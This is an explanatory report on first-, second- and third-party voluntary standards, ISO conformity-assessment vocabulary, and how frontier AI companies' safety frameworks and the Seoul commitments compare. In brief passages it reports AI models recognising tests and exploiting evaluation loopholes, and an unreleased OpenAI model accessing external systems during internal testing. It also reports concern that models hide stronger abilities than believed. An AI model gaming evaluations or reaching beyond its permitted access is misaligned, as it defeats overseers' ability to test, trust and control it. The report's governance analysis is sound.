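# First-, second- and third-party voluntary standards and the place of AI safety frameworks among them

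## Three kinds of voluntary standard and how to tell them apart

A voluntary standard is a set of requirements that no law obliges a company to adopt. Such standards cover product safety, pollution, working conditions, forestry and many other areas. Writers commonly sort them into three kinds. First-party standards are codes that a company writes for itself. Second-party standards are codes that an industry association writes and oversees for its members. Third-party standards come from outside both the company and its industry association, and an independent body checks whether companies comply. The distinction matters because those who rely on a standard can seldom see whether a company follows it.

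Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, have also adopted voluntary standards. A safety framework is a company's published policy on the dangerous capabilities it tests for, the thresholds at which it acts, and what it then does. AI companies announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments) at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Much of the research on voluntary standards covers farming, forestry and manufacturing, where they have a longer history. *Sustainability Standards* (Lambin and Thorlakson, 2018) reports that certified farmland grew by 11% a year between 2000 and 2012 but still made up only 1.1% of the world's cropland. The share was at least 10% for coffee, cocoa, tea and palm oil.

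In all these fields, a claim to meet a standard can be hard to check. Matus (2010), in *Standardization, Certification, and Labeling*, illustrates this with an apple. A shopper can judge its colour and firmness before buying it and its taste on eating it, but can never learn from the apple how growing it affected the environment. Economists call a product with such permanently hidden qualities a credence good. Some standards are easy to check. American wall sockets share one shape, and anyone with a plug can quickly check whether a socket fits. A company's safety practice is much more like the way the apple was grown. If a company promises to test every product for a certain danger before release and to hold back any that fails, a customer can use the product for years without learning whether the company ran the test or what the staff did with an awkward result.

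### The basic terms

Matus uses "standard" for the criteria that apply to the making, use or attributes of a product, process or service. The terms for checking whether someone meets a standard come largely from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies. The broadest term in ISO's vocabulary *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020) is "conformity assessment", which means any activity that shows whether a product, process, organisation or claim meets stated requirements.

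Tests and audits both fall under that heading. A test uses a set procedure to determine a characteristic of a thing, such as the amount of lead in a paint or a car's stopping distance. An audit is a systematic examination of evidence against stated criteria. ISO adds that the criteria must exist before the audit begins, since otherwise the auditor doesn't know which information to collect. Without criteria, an auditor could describe a company but would have no basis for passing or failing it.

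After the testing or auditing, someone has to review the results, decide whether they suffice and issue a statement of the conclusion in their own name. ISO calls this statement a declaration when a company makes it about itself, and a certification only when an independent body issues it. ISO has no term for such a statement from a customer. Certification carries weight because the certifier can refuse it at the start and suspend or withdraw it later. *Setting the Standard*, in which the certification company Control Union describes its own trade, gives the same two steps. The certifier audits the brand against the standard owner's criteria, then issues or refuses the certificate. According to ISO, the statement is not in itself a contractual or legal guarantee, and it always has a limited scope, so a certificate for one factory doesn't cover the company's other factories.

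Accreditation is formal recognition that an auditor or certifier is competent and impartial. The bodies that grant it "certify the certifiers", in the words of *Big Third-Party Certifiers and the Construction of Transnational Regulation*. Accreditation covers only particular activities, so being accredited to certify environmental management does not show that a firm can judge the safety of an AI model.

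"Voluntary" describes a standard's legal position, which can change while the text stays the same. LEED, a rating system for green buildings, started as a private scheme that no builder had to use. Boston then required every new commercial project of more than 50,000 square feet to follow it, as Matus recounts.

### One vocabulary, several meanings

The three kinds come from a typology by Gereffi, Garcia-Johnson and Sasser in *The NGO-Industrial Complex* (2001), which sorts standards by who is behind them: the company itself (first-party), its industry association (second-party) or an outside group (third-party). A fourth category covers standards that governments or international bodies sponsor. Gereffi and his colleagues were studying how activists shamed large companies into adopting codes of conduct and opening factories in poor countries to inspection. They asked whether the resulting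 arrangements helped workers and the environment or merely weakened local governments while raising company profits.

The fourth category does not rank above the other three, because it identifies only a scheme's sponsor. Even a scheme sponsored by the UN may not check whether participants comply. Businesses that join the United Nations Global Compact undertake to support ten principles drawn from UN conventions, and about 8,000 were participating in 2015. The consumer research group Ethical Consumer found that the Compact ran no monitoring or auditing, direct or indirect.

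ISO uses the terms "first-party", "second-party" and "third-party" differently, to describe who performs a check, regardless of who wrote the rules. A first party is the organisation that provides the thing being checked, or is itself being checked. ISO's examples include designers, owners, advertisers and investors. A second party has a user's interest in the thing. Second parties include purchasers, potential customers, consumer organisations, government procurement offices and regulators who apply consumer-protection law. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the thing.

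In doubtful cases, the category depends on who controls the work. A consultant who carries out an internal audit on a company's behalf and under its control is doing first-party work, in ISO's terms. An audit firm that inspects a factory for a retailer, under the retailer's control, is doing second-party work. It makes no difference whether the consultant or audit firm is independent in the rest of its business.

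"Second party" has still other meanings. Lambin and Thorlakson use it for a party associated with the firm. The American Chemistry Council's *Illustrating Progress & Performance*, an industry leaflet on audits, defines it as an entity with a business or other formal relationship to the organisation under audit. Kiwa's *What is first, second and third-party certification?* defines it as an association to which the assessed company belongs, which departs from ISO usage even though Kiwa is a certification company. WhichFish, an Australian seafood guide, comes close to the 2001 typology but puts non-governmental organisations (NGOs) in the middle category with trade associations if they both write the standard and judge compliance with it. Its third-party category is for accredited certifiers that take no part in writing the rules.

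*Harnessing Private Regulation* (McAllister 2014) divides private regulation into self-regulation, supply-chain contracting, and voluntary certification and labelling. Supply-chain contracting relies on the customer's power over a supplier, so it corresponds to ISO's second party and has little to do with industry associations.

These differences cause errors. Suppose an AI developer reports "second-party assurance" of its safety practices. A reader who knows ISO's vocabulary will assume that a customer with its own money at stake went through the records. If the developer means that its trade association looked at them, the reader may overestimate how sceptical the examiner was. Member companies often control their association, in which case ISO's control test would make the association's check close to a first-party one.

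A reader who has learned that third-party checks are best can easily make the opposite error. ISO lists regulators as second parties, so this reader will rank a regulator's inspection below a visit from a certifier the company hired. ISO's definitions do not support that ranking, because they classify checkers by their interest in the object being checked and do not grade them. The word "certification" can also mislead. Kiwa and WhichFish both use "first-party certification" for what ISO calls a declaration, which lets a company call itself certified on its own authority. From here on, "second-party standard" always means an association's code, and "customer audit" means a check by a customer.

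Lambin and Thorlakson offer a way out of much of this, in a table that keeps the author of a standard apart from its monitor. In simplified form:

| Type of standard | Who sets it | Who monitors it | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-led voluntary certification | Government, often with input from NGOs, companies and producers | Third party | USDA Organic |
| NGO certification | An NGO | Third party | Fair Trade, Rainforest Alliance |
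| Multistakeholder certification | NGOs, companies and producers | Second or third party | Forest Stewardship Council, Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil |
| Industry standard | A group of companies | First, second or third party | GlobalGAP, Responsible Care |
| Company-led standard | One company | First, second or third party | Unilever Sustainable Agriculture Code |

For the last two types, readers cannot infer who monitors a standard from who wrote it. A company can write its own code and submit to an outside auditor, and an association can write a code but let each member report on itself. A typology that gives each scheme only one label therefore leaves out either who wrote the standard or who monitors it.

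### Five questions to ask of any scheme

The remedy is to ask five questions and keep the answers apart:

1. Who writes the rules?
2. Who checks whether the company keeps them?
3. Who chooses and pays the checker?
4. Who sees the findings?
5. What follows from failure?

The five answers together make up a scheme's profile. The profile was devised for this report and has no official standing, but the thinking behind it is older. Ha (2012), in *Literature Review on Voluntary Social and Environmental Standards and Governance*, describes Tracey Roberts's argument that private schemes should be sorted by regulatory function (agenda-setting, negotiation of standards, implementation, monitoring, enforcement) rather than by the type of organisation that started them, because only then can anyone compare how well two schemes do the same job. Ha also reports that the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization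 (FAO) classifies fisheries standards separately by who developed them and how compliance is verified. The profile adds who pays the checker and who gets to read the results, which neither Roberts's list nor the FAO's headings include, as Ha reports them.

Who can change the rules matters as well as who drafted them. ISO distinguishes a "participant" in a scheme, which operates under its rules, from a "member", which helps develop, revise or approve them. A company that joins a certification scheme as a participant has to accept the rules as they are. In its own trade association, the same company may well be a member in ISO's sense and have a say when a rule becomes inconvenient. A company that wrote its own code can change it without anyone else's agreement.

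The checker may be a department of the company, the association, a customer, a certifier or a regulator, or there may be no checker. If an outside firm does the checking, the result of ISO's control test depends on whether the firm decides for itself what to examine and what to conclude or acts under the company's direction.

The third question involves money, and here ISO distinguishes independence from impartiality, two qualities that everyday talk of "independent" auditors blurs together. ISO defines independence as freedom from another organisation's control or authority, and impartiality as objectivity about the outcome, which it explains as freedom from bias or from conflicts of interest. A certifier can easily be independent without being impartial, since it may take no orders from the company but still want its contract renewed. *Surveying the Landscape* (Vollmer, 2010) reports that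 several certification schemes put the cost directly on the producer, and Matus likewise warns that third-party certifiers can be self-interested. A certifier's audit is still third-party work when the company pays for it, but the payment is a reason to ask whether anyone, such as an accreditation body, oversees the certifier.

An audit can produce a long report while the public sees only a certificate, which states that the company passed and what the audit covered. The certificate doesn't show whether the company passed easily or only barely, after three warnings. The full report may go to a customer or the association, or only to the company. Publishing it also lets outsiders judge the auditor's work.

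A company that fails to meet a standard can lose its certificate, its contract or its membership of the association, or it can face no penalty. Standards also differ in what counts as failing. Lambin and Thorlakson treat whether suppliers must conform to a standard, or need only show improvement towards a goal, as one element of its stringency. A missing certificate doesn't prove failure, because ISO's reasons for suspending one include a request from the client and the certifier's decision to stop doing that type of work for a while.

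### Two worked cases

In the first example, a carmaker buys brake pads from a supplier and audits the supplier's factory. The carmaker, not the supplier or its trade association, sets the requirements and writes them into the purchase contract. The carmaker's staff audit the factory, or a firm does so under their direction, which ISO would treat the same way. The carmaker chooses and pays the auditor. It sees all the findings, the supplier probably sees most of them, and the public sees none. If the supplier fails the audit, it may lose the contract.

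This arrangement has no obvious place in the 2001 typology, but the profile can describe it without assigning it to a type. Its strength is that the examiner, unlike many certifiers, doesn't depend on the examined company for a fee and can punish it severely. Its weaknesses are that the findings are secret and the customer's interest is narrow. A carmaker cares whether the brakes work but may not care what the factory pours into the river. Matus also describes a practical limit of inspection, which is that customers can visit only so often, and factories have sent under-age workers away for the day of the visit.

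The second case is a factory with an accredited certificate against ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management. National standards bodies agree the text within ISO, where each country has one representative, so a single company has little influence over it. An accredited certification body checks the factory, whose owner normally chooses and pays that body. The public learns that the certificate exists and what it covers, but the detailed findings usually stay between the certifier and the client. If the factory fails, the certifier can refuse, suspend or withdraw the certificate. The consequences depend on the factory's customers, and would be serious in the many industries where, as Vollmer observes, ISO 14001 has become a practical requirement for doing business internationally.

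On four of the five questions, ISO 14001 looks like a textbook third-party standard, with the usual reservation about who pays. But the first question has two answers, because ISO wrote the rules for the management system and each company chose the starting point from which it has to improve. The standard doesn't demand particular practical changes. As Vollmer explains, each firm commits itself to continual improvement from its own baseline, and critics complain that a firm can use its certificate to present trivial changes as a great achievement. Two factories with identical certificates may pollute at very different levels. Any standard that tells companies to set their own targets and then keep to them will have a similarly divided answer to the first question.

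It follows that the customer's audit may well be the more demanding of the two, though the certificate has the more independent checker.

### Common misplacements

People who classify a scheme by instinct tend to go by its most independent feature. In Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme for health, safety and the environment, that feature is the audits. The American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association in the United States, reasonably describes them as third-party, since independent firms carry them out and an outside standards organisation oversees those firms. But the association owns the rules and sets criteria that the audit firms must meet, so the programme is a second-party standard with third-party audits. Similarly, a company's own programme does not become a third-party standard when an outsider verifies it. Control Union, which has clients with their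 own programmes, notes as a drawback that each applies to only one company.

Critics sometimes make the opposite, less common mistake of dismissing an audit as worthless because the company wrote the rules. An outside auditor can establish quite reliably whether a company did what it said it would do, which is a separate question from whether it should have promised more.

It is also a mistake to treat a test as a certificate. In AI, tests of what a model can do or tends to do are usually called evaluations. Even if an outside laboratory runs one with complete independence and publishes every figure, the result is still a finding about the model. It becomes evidence of compliance only when it is compared with a stated requirement and someone reviews the comparison and decides whether the requirement has been met. If a company has promised to restrict a model that scores above some threshold,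 an evaluation can supply the score, but testing the model's abilities can't show whether the company then restricted it.

Lastly, people often mistake an announcement for a practice. Matus applies the economists' term "cheap talk" to certification that has a lax standard or no monitoring or reporting. She imagines a maker of cleaning products that invests in an "all-natural" line and gains a good reputation for it. A competitor prints the same words on its own bottles and shares the benefit at almost no cost, since shoppers can't check either claim. If this happens often enough, shoppers stop believing any company. Matus also draws on work by King, Lenox and Terlaak, who separate the decision to adopt a practice from the decision to certify it. Some firms adopt a practice without certifying it, while others hold a certificate, particularly for a management system, without having adopted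 the underlying practices. An announcement is therefore weak evidence that a company follows a practice, and the absence of one doesn't show that the company is careless.

A company that says "our safety practices are independently audited" has at best answered the second question. The reader still needs to know which rules the auditor applied, whether the company wrote them, who hired the auditor, who has read the report, and what would have happened if the auditor had found a breach. It would also help to know whether "audited" means that someone compared the company's conduct with criteria or tested a model.

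### The ladder

Of the three kinds of standard, a company's own code is the least independent of the company, an association's code is in the middle, and a third-party standard is the most independent. A scheme becomes more independent when a more independent body takes over writing the rules, checking compliance or imposing sanctions. These functions can move separately. For instance, a company can have an outsider check its compliance while still writing the rules itself.

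Two claims often accompany this ladder. The first is that schemes move up it over time, as critics and customers demand more than a company's word. The second is that companies behave better under schemes higher up. Both are plausible hypotheses, but the ladder only ranks schemes, so they need testing against the record of other industries.

One reason for caution is the 33/50 programme, which the US Environmental Protection Agency ran in the early 1990s. The agency invited companies to cut their emissions of 17 toxic chemicals. Companies set their own goals, reported their own progress and faced no penalty for falling short. This puts the programme near the bottom of the ladder, except that a government agency sponsored it. According to Matus, participants nevertheless beat their goals and cut emissions by more than other companies did, and the agency reached its overall target of a 50%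 reduction a year early. The companies that volunteered may already have been planning cuts, and the law already required firms to report their emissions of these chemicals, so the programme did not rely on voluntary reporting alone. Even with these caveats, the outcome would be hard to predict from the ladder alone.

Good Market's *Participatory Guarantee Systems and Third Party Certifications* (2026) compares ordinary certification with participatory guarantee systems, in which people who trade with one another take part in the checking. It describes both as having verifiable standards, evidence requirements for each standard, and regular assessment of the evidence. Good Market recommends participatory systems only for purpose-driven enterprises whose trade rests on relationships, where closeness to the company is supposed to be an advantage. This rules out most large industries.

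Matus reports that people trust certification less when it is internal to a firm or part of an industry association, and suggests that this may be because they think cheating is easier there. They could be right, but the difference is hard to measure because companies choose their schemes, and those with the least to hide may choose the strictest. When Lambin and Thorlakson reviewed the research in 2018, they found few studies that compared competing certifications, corrected for this selection, and included uncertified producers for comparison.

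## Placing the companies' own safety frameworks

Frontier AI companies write the safety frameworks they have to follow, so by authorship every framework is a first-party standard. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023 and called it the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed that December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in the AI policy archive AGORA, summarises it as a way to track catastrophic risks and limit development or release according to risk level. Google DeepMind's equivalent is the Frontier Safety Framework. In the Seoul commitments, sixteen companies promised to publish such a framework, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had one by December 2025. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates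 AI models, introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023, so its paper compares variations on its own proposal.

### From a threat to a decision

Biological weapons are a good example of how a framework works, since eleven of the twelve companies cover them in some form. A company first describes the threat, such as a person with some scientific training using a model to produce a known pathogen. It then sets a capability threshold, the level of model ability at which the company must take new precautions. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold in this area if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats.

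Next, staff test the model. A careless test can make a model look harmless, so testers try to draw out everything it can do, which METR calls capability elicitation. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its own record and found that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason in steps and taking the best of several attempts (Anthropic, 2026). Without these techniques, a model might score below its actual ability.

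A model that crosses the threshold needs safeguards. Some protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief could run a stolen copy without the company's filters. Others limit what customers can get from the model, for instance with programs that scan requests and block dangerous ones. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards before a model at the High level is released. It also requires safeguards during development at the "Critical" level, where a model could open up entirely new routes to severe harm.

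At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders assesses whether the safeguards are good enough and makes a recommendation, such as approving release or asking for more tests or stronger protection. The company's leadership makes the final decision.

### How far the frameworks differ

Thresholds that sound alike can measure different things. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind's weapons threshold, in the version METR compared (3.0), concerns the additional harm expected relative to a world without generative AI. Anthropic's suggested baseline for novel biological weapons is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Two companies could therefore test the same model competently and disagree on whether it had crossed a threshold.

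The companies' frameworks also cover different risks. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concentrates on biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation as a critical risk, but Google DeepMind lists harmful manipulation among the threats it covers. This voluntary arrangement does not require either company to justify the difference to anyone.

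Later adopters' frameworks vary more. Amazon commits to applying "appropriate safeguards" when a model crosses one of its critical thresholds, and METR finds that Amazon's framework has conditions for halting release but none for halting development. xAI publishes quantitative thresholds that it "may utilize", which leaves it free not to use them. METR finds neither capability thresholds nor halting conditions in Cohere's framework, which covers malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. These are serious matters, but they differ in kind from risks such as pandemics.

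Across the twelve frameworks METR found:

| Element | Frameworks that contain it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on release | 12 |
| Some form of accountability | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Full elicitation in tests | 7 |

METR counts intentions to set up oversight, so the perfect score for accountability doesn't mean that every company has oversight in place. The tally also records only whether an element is present, and a vague threshold counts the same as a precise one. It doesn't show whether any company did what it wrote down.

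### The five questions applied

The table below gives answers to the previous section's five questions for Anthropic and OpenAI. It is based on version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, and the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust ("the Trust" in the table) is a body separate from its board of directors, and its Responsible Scaling Officer is the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy.

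| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes; the board approves them after consulting the Trust | OpenAI; its Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models |
| Who checks? | Staff assess the risks; the chief executive and the officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. Outsiders review procedure about once a year, and risk reports in certain cases | The Safety Advisory Group reviews safeguards; OpenAI's leadership decides |
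| Who chooses and pays the checker? | Anthropic chooses; the Trust must approve reviewers of risk reports. The policy has no clause on fees | OpenAI, since the group consists of its own staff |
| Who sees the findings? | The public gets a redacted risk report; the board, the Trust and at least 200 employees get the full one | OpenAI's leadership receives the group's recommendations |
| What follows from failure? | Anthropic investigates and corrects; it must tell its board of a substantiated breach with a material safety risk, and may tell the public | OpenAI holds back a High model until it judges the safeguards sufficient |

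Google DeepMind's framework has the same basic structure. The company sets its own Critical Capability Levels. According to METR, the framework includes conditions for halting both release and development, and states an intention to establish internal and external oversight. That intention places it much lower on the ladder than a named reviewer with the right to publish would.

All three companies set their own thresholds. At Anthropic and OpenAI, company leaders also decide what to do once a model has crossed one. Most of the outside involvement appears in Anthropic's column, and anyone judging a claim of independent review needs to read two of the clauses there closely.

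The first is the yearly check, for which Anthropic commissions a third party to assess whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The policy limits this review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The review is an audit in the proper sense because its criteria are fixed beforehand, and if Anthropic passed, it could truthfully call itself independently audited. Passing would show, for example, that Anthropic published its reports on schedule, but not that its judgement about a dangerous model was right.

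The second concerns the people who review risk reports. The policy bars them from having a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there, and it rules out teams whose income and success depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies. These conditions cover both impartiality and independence, which many certification schemes fail to do. Read literally, though, the last condition would allow a firm that earns most of its income from AI developers.

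### Version 3.0, which moved in two directions

Anthropic's policy rewrite of 24 February 2026 is a good test of the ladder because no single rung describes it. Under the earlier policy, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, regardless of what its competitors did. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment and separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally".

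The two lists differ clearly on novel biological weapons. Anthropic recommends that the industry protect models well enough that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to steal one or trick it into helping them. Anthropic itself plans to use safeguards at least as strong as those it already uses against less capable attackers, apply them to more kinds of use, and advise governments on policy.

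An appendix keeps part of the old commitment for two cases. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a "highly capable" model, it will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its close competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until it matches their precautions. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either case applies. It also says that it remains free to pause at any other time and would strongly consider doing so, but an auditor could not test that statement of attitude.

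Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem, since the total risk depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stops while others carry on, the least careful developers determine the pace of development, and the careful company loses its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic adds that this has not yet happened but looks likely enough to prepare for. Its announcement of the new version also presents the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

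The employee who led the work defends it more bluntly in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, saying that the company could always revise the policy and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers made no similar ones. But the employee accepts that Anthropic was responsible for readers' impression that it had bound itself to the commitments, and adds that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work.

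This is a fair description of what a first-party promise is worth. It is also an uncomfortable defence, because a pledge that lapses when competitors don't match it stops applying just when people would want to rely on it.

Outside reaction was mixed. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research group, welcomes the new reports but points out that they still rest largely on self-reporting. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. Even so, it concludes that honesty about constraints is better than keeping commitments the company won't follow, and says its final verdict will depend on how Anthropic carries out the changes and how other companies react.

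Anthropic's additions are substantive. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, in which it must explain why the benefits of its models justify their risks. The August 2026 report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), goes through its argument about misaligned models claim by claim and then lists ways the argument might fail, including that the models have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes. A separate Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals. Outside reviewers, when Anthropic uses them, see nearly everything and may publish anything except confidential information, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

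The duty to use them is narrow, however. A full outside review is compulsory only if a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has redacted so much that a reader of the public version couldn't assess its conclusions. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. The review also comes late, after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved the report. Reviewers get the report within a week of when the board and the Trust do, and have 30 days to make comments, which can embarrass the company but can't stop a release.

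A later amendment, version 3.2 in April 2026, improved the framework by letting the Trust demand an outside review on its own initiative and requiring Anthropic to get the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewer. Overall, the 2026 changes did not alter who writes the rules, but they made the findings more open, added some outside checking, and softened the consequences of inadequate safeguards.

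### Who should write the rules while the science is young?

A decent argument for companies writing their own rules is that nobody yet knows what the right ones are. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. An outside body that fixed its tests in 2023 might now be certifying models using tests they can recognize. Anthropic abandoned prespecified evaluations in 2024 partly because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance.

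Companies can also change their own rules at a pace that an international standards committee would struggle to match. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that in August OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of one kind and began preparing another version of its framework, after an unreleased OpenAI model had accessed external systems during internal testing.

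A company's staff know things an outsider might not think to ask about, such as which unreleased models the company already uses internally. Anthropic's risk reports have to cover some of those models.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that one company's example can influence others. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. Once a few had done so, he writes, other companies almost always became more interested in that practice. This is plausible, though Amodei runs the company that benefits from the account. A company's example can also spread weaker practices, which is GovAI's fear about version 3.0.

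Critics counter that companies define, test and interpret their own standard. Anthropic's record offers evidence for both sides, partly because Anthropic publishes so much of it. In 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after the three-month limit in its policy. The delay was trivial, and the company explained that the extra time had produced better tests, but it responded by extending the limit to six months. People who have run testing programmes may find that sensible, though a certifier would not normally let a company that missed a deadline rewrite it.

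The roadmap raises a similar but milder difficulty. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding ways round its own safeguards at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for reporting such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company judged the goal complete on 6 October, almost three months early, and removed it from the list on 19 October. Anthropic had published the criterion beforehand, so outsiders know what it claims to have achieved, but the company itself assessed whether it had met that criterion.

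The threshold for automated AI research shows how much interpretation can matter. Anthropic added it in 2024, split it in two in 2025, and redefined it in April and again in July 2026. The company now counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at double the previous rate, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. The July revision settled that a steady overall rate of progress would not count, even if Anthropic estimated that progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and the revisions may well be honest attempts to get a hard definition right, but the company made them while its models were approaching the threshold. METR's *Review of the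 "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed it.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article (Zinner, 2026), quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had published a safety document for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which stated with some uncertainty that this model had not met the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true. But outside review becomes compulsory only when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold, and it isn't clear whether declaring the threshold met because of expected progress makes any existing model "highly capable". The policy leaves such judgement calls to the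 Responsible Scaling Officer, so outsiders can argue for the stricter reading but cannot impose it. Anthropic may still choose that reading, and it has already let METR examine unredacted material.

Competition gives companies another reason to write lenient rules, even when their leaders know what stricter ones would look like. On 30 November, Amodei recommended that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, and said it might lengthen the period. It also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to work on security, so it was willing to accept some disadvantage alone. Amodei proposes to address the difference through laws requiring risk assessments, testing and auditing for all frontier developers.

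Legislators have so far let companies draft their own safety frameworks. California requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but each developer still decides much of what its framework contains. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate document to meet such requirements, while the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach.

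## Placing the Seoul commitments

Most of the twelve companies that have a safety framework published it after promising governments that they would. The United Kingdom and South Korea hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. On the first day, they announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the UK government said the two hosts had "secured". The sixteen were Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM, Inflection AI, Cohere, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, G42, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI had also signed by 7 February 2025 (MLex, 2025), bringing the total to twenty.

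Two other documents from the same summit are easy to confuse with this one. Fourteen companies, including Google and Samsung, signed a Seoul AI Business Pledge on the second day. According to TRT World's *Top AI firms pledge 'responsible' tech development*, they promised to "minimise risks" and to help vulnerable people, but did not say how. Ten countries and the European Union also agreed their own statement, which appears in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) and only notes the companies' commitments.

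### What the companies promised

The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company first undertakes to publish a safety framework on severe risks by the next summit, in France. Eight numbered undertakings follow, under three outcomes.

| Outcome | Paragraph | What the company undertakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Managing risk | I | Assess a model's risks throughout its life, including before release |
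| | II | Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and monitor how close a model is to them |
| | III | Explain how safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds |
| | IV | Set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold |
| | V | Keep improving its ability to do all this |
| 2. Accountability | VI | Keep to paragraphs I to V, and assign people and resources to the job |
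| 3. Transparency | VII | Tell the public how it is carrying out the commitments, except where this would add to the risk or give away disproportionately sensitive commercial information |
| | VIII | Explain what part outsiders play, if any |

Most of the other commitments depend on paragraph II. Each company chooses its own thresholds, explains how it chose them, and gives examples of situations it would find intolerable. It can define a threshold by what a model can do, by an estimate of risk, or by the safeguards in place and the setting in which people use the model. A note at the end adds that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. A company that promises only to act responsibly hasn't met this condition.

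Paragraph IV contains the strongest promise. "In the extreme", companies commit not to develop or deploy a model at all if they can't keep its risks below the thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges how much risk remains after its safeguards, so a company that set its thresholds high enough could keep this promise without ever holding back a model.

Under the commitments, companies' approaches to the undertakings "may evolve", provided that the companies publish the change and their reasons. Taken literally, this allows them to change even the promise to halt. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it dropped its unconditional commitment to hold back inadequately protected models. A strict reader could say that Anthropic went back on paragraph IV by doing so. Anthropic could reply that it announced the change, gave its reasons, and still has conditions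 under which it would delay a model. Both readings are defensible, and the commitments give nobody the authority to choose between them.

The wording on outsiders is even looser. The phrase "as appropriate" appears four times, qualifying the use of outside test results, the role of governments in setting thresholds, and the sharing of confidential details with governments. Paragraph VIII commits companies to explain "how, if at all" outsiders help assess the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it, so a company can comply by stating that it involves no outsiders.

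At the first summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four leading developers made a firmer promise to open their models to testing before release. In late April 2024, shortly before the Seoul summit, Politico reported that three of the four had not yet given the UK's AI safety institute this access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

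### Three possible placements

The first of the five questions is who writes the rules. For the Seoul commitments, governments and companies agreed on a common text, and each company then writes the thresholds, safeguards and procedures that determine what it has to do.

Paragraph VI makes each company responsible for checking its own compliance. If a company wants an outside checker, it chooses one and presumably pays. The public sees what the company publishes, though the company's home government may see more. The text contains no penalty for failure, no complaints procedure and no means of removing a signatory. The official page, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists one update since publication, which added names.

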